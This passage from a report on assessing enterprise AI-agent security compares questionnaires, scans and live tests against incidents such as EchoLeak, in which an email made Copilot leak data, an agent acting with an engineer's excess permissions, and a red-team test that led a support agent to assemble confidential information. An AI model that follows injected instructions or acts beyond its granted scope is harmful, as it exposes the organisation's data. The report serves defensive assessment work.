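| The ServiceNow flaw, which let an outsider impersonate staff | No | Partly, by flagging the unused example agent and the weak account linking | Perhaps, but the tester would have needed the secret that all customers shared |
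| The Kiro incident, in which an agent could use an engineer's broad permissions | Perhaps, if it asked who approves an agent's changes | Yes, by finding the excess permissions | Yes, in a test copy of the system |
| The Copilot labelling fault, which let it summarise protected emails | No | No, because the settings were correct | Yes, if the test covered Sent Items or Drafts |
| The Copilot audit-log flaw, which left some file access unrecorded | No | No, because logging was switched on | Probably, if the tester repeated the request enough times |
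| EchoLeak, in which an email made Copilot leak data | No | No, although it could list what Copilot was able to read | Only if the tester found a new way past Microsoft's filters |

Live tests do best in this comparison, but it overstates how well they would have worked at the time. Without knowing about the labelling fault, a tester in January 2026 had no special reason to test Sent Items. Four of the five faults were in a supplier's software, so a customer who found one would have needed the supplier to fix it.

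The CIO.com article describes a test done without that hindsight. Its author attacked an internal IT support agent that could read support tickets, policy documents and the staff directory, and could draft replies but not send them. Within two hours, a routine request had led the agent to piece together a confidential reorganisation. Every permission was set as the company intended, so a scan would have found nothing wrong. This is one person's account of one unnamed company, but only a test of the whole task is likely to reveal this kind of fault.

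Scans can cover more agents than live tests. A scan can check the permissions of all 40 of an insurer's agents in an afternoon, while a careful live test might cover two or three. Questionnaires are weakest on technical facts. When Baron asked how often agents' credentials changed, 33% of respondents didn't know, though a scan could often have shown this. But questionnaires are cheap, and an assessor can use an "I don't know" to decide where to look.

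Adversarial testing would have caught most of these faults, but few organisations do it. SecurityInfoWatch reports that 19% of NeuralTrust's respondents carried out such testing, while 42% monitored agents' activity. A client with a limited budget could scan everything and save live tests for agents that can move money, change important records or send data outside the organisation.

### How soon a report goes out of date

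An assessment describes the agents, permissions and models in place on the day it is done. A department can connect a new tool the next day, and a supplier can replace the model without changing the client's settings. Otsuka and colleagues add that checking an agent at a single point in time is "inherently incomplete" even if nothing changes, because the same input can produce different outputs.

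The number of accounts to check is also rising. In a 2026 SANS survey, 76% of organisations reported growth in accounts and keys that belong to software, according to ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates*. USDM's *Agents Without Owners* cites Cisco survey data in which 83% of security leaders agreed that business units were deploying agents faster than security teams could assess them.

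Most organisations still seem to rely on occasional checks. In the survey SecureWorld reported, 34.2% checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act, and the rest relied on periodic reviews or standing permissions. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that only 7% enforced their AI governance in real time.

More frequent checks shorten the time it takes to find a gap, but not the time it takes to fix it. Suppose an agent receives an excessive permission on a random day, and the company takes 30 days to remove it after finding it. With a review every 90 days, the permission stays in place for 75 days on average, 45 before the review finds it and 30 before the company removes it. A weekly scan cuts the average to about 34 days. An hourly scan would save only three or four more days, so a company that already scans weekly would gain more from faster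 repairs.

The Copilot labelling fault shows the same thing for live tests. Customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft expected to finish the fix by 24 February, 34 days later. A company running the right test quarterly would have had just over a one-in-three chance of testing during that period. A monthly test would have caught the fault unless the fix reached the company's tenant early.

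Vendors sell continuous monitoring as the solution, and it works well for changes that software can detect, such as new agents, new permissions and missing owners. It is less useful when nobody can act on the results. In the Zenity survey, 58% of respondents said detection and response took five hours or longer, and in the Token survey, only 11% automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope.

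Continuous checks also cover only the rules that somebody has written. Software can report every day that an agent's permissions match the approved list, but it can't easily judge whether the list was sensible or whether the company still needs the agent. Someone who understands the business has to judge that, and if asked every week, they would probably tire and approve without much thought, as people do with constant permission requests.

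A sensible schedule is to scan inventories and permissions every week, repeat a small set of live tests every month, and have people review each agent's purpose and access once or twice a year. If an agent gets a new model, tool, data source or power to act, the company should repeat the relevant tests before the change goes live. The assessment report can help by listing, for each agent, the changes that would invalidate the findings.
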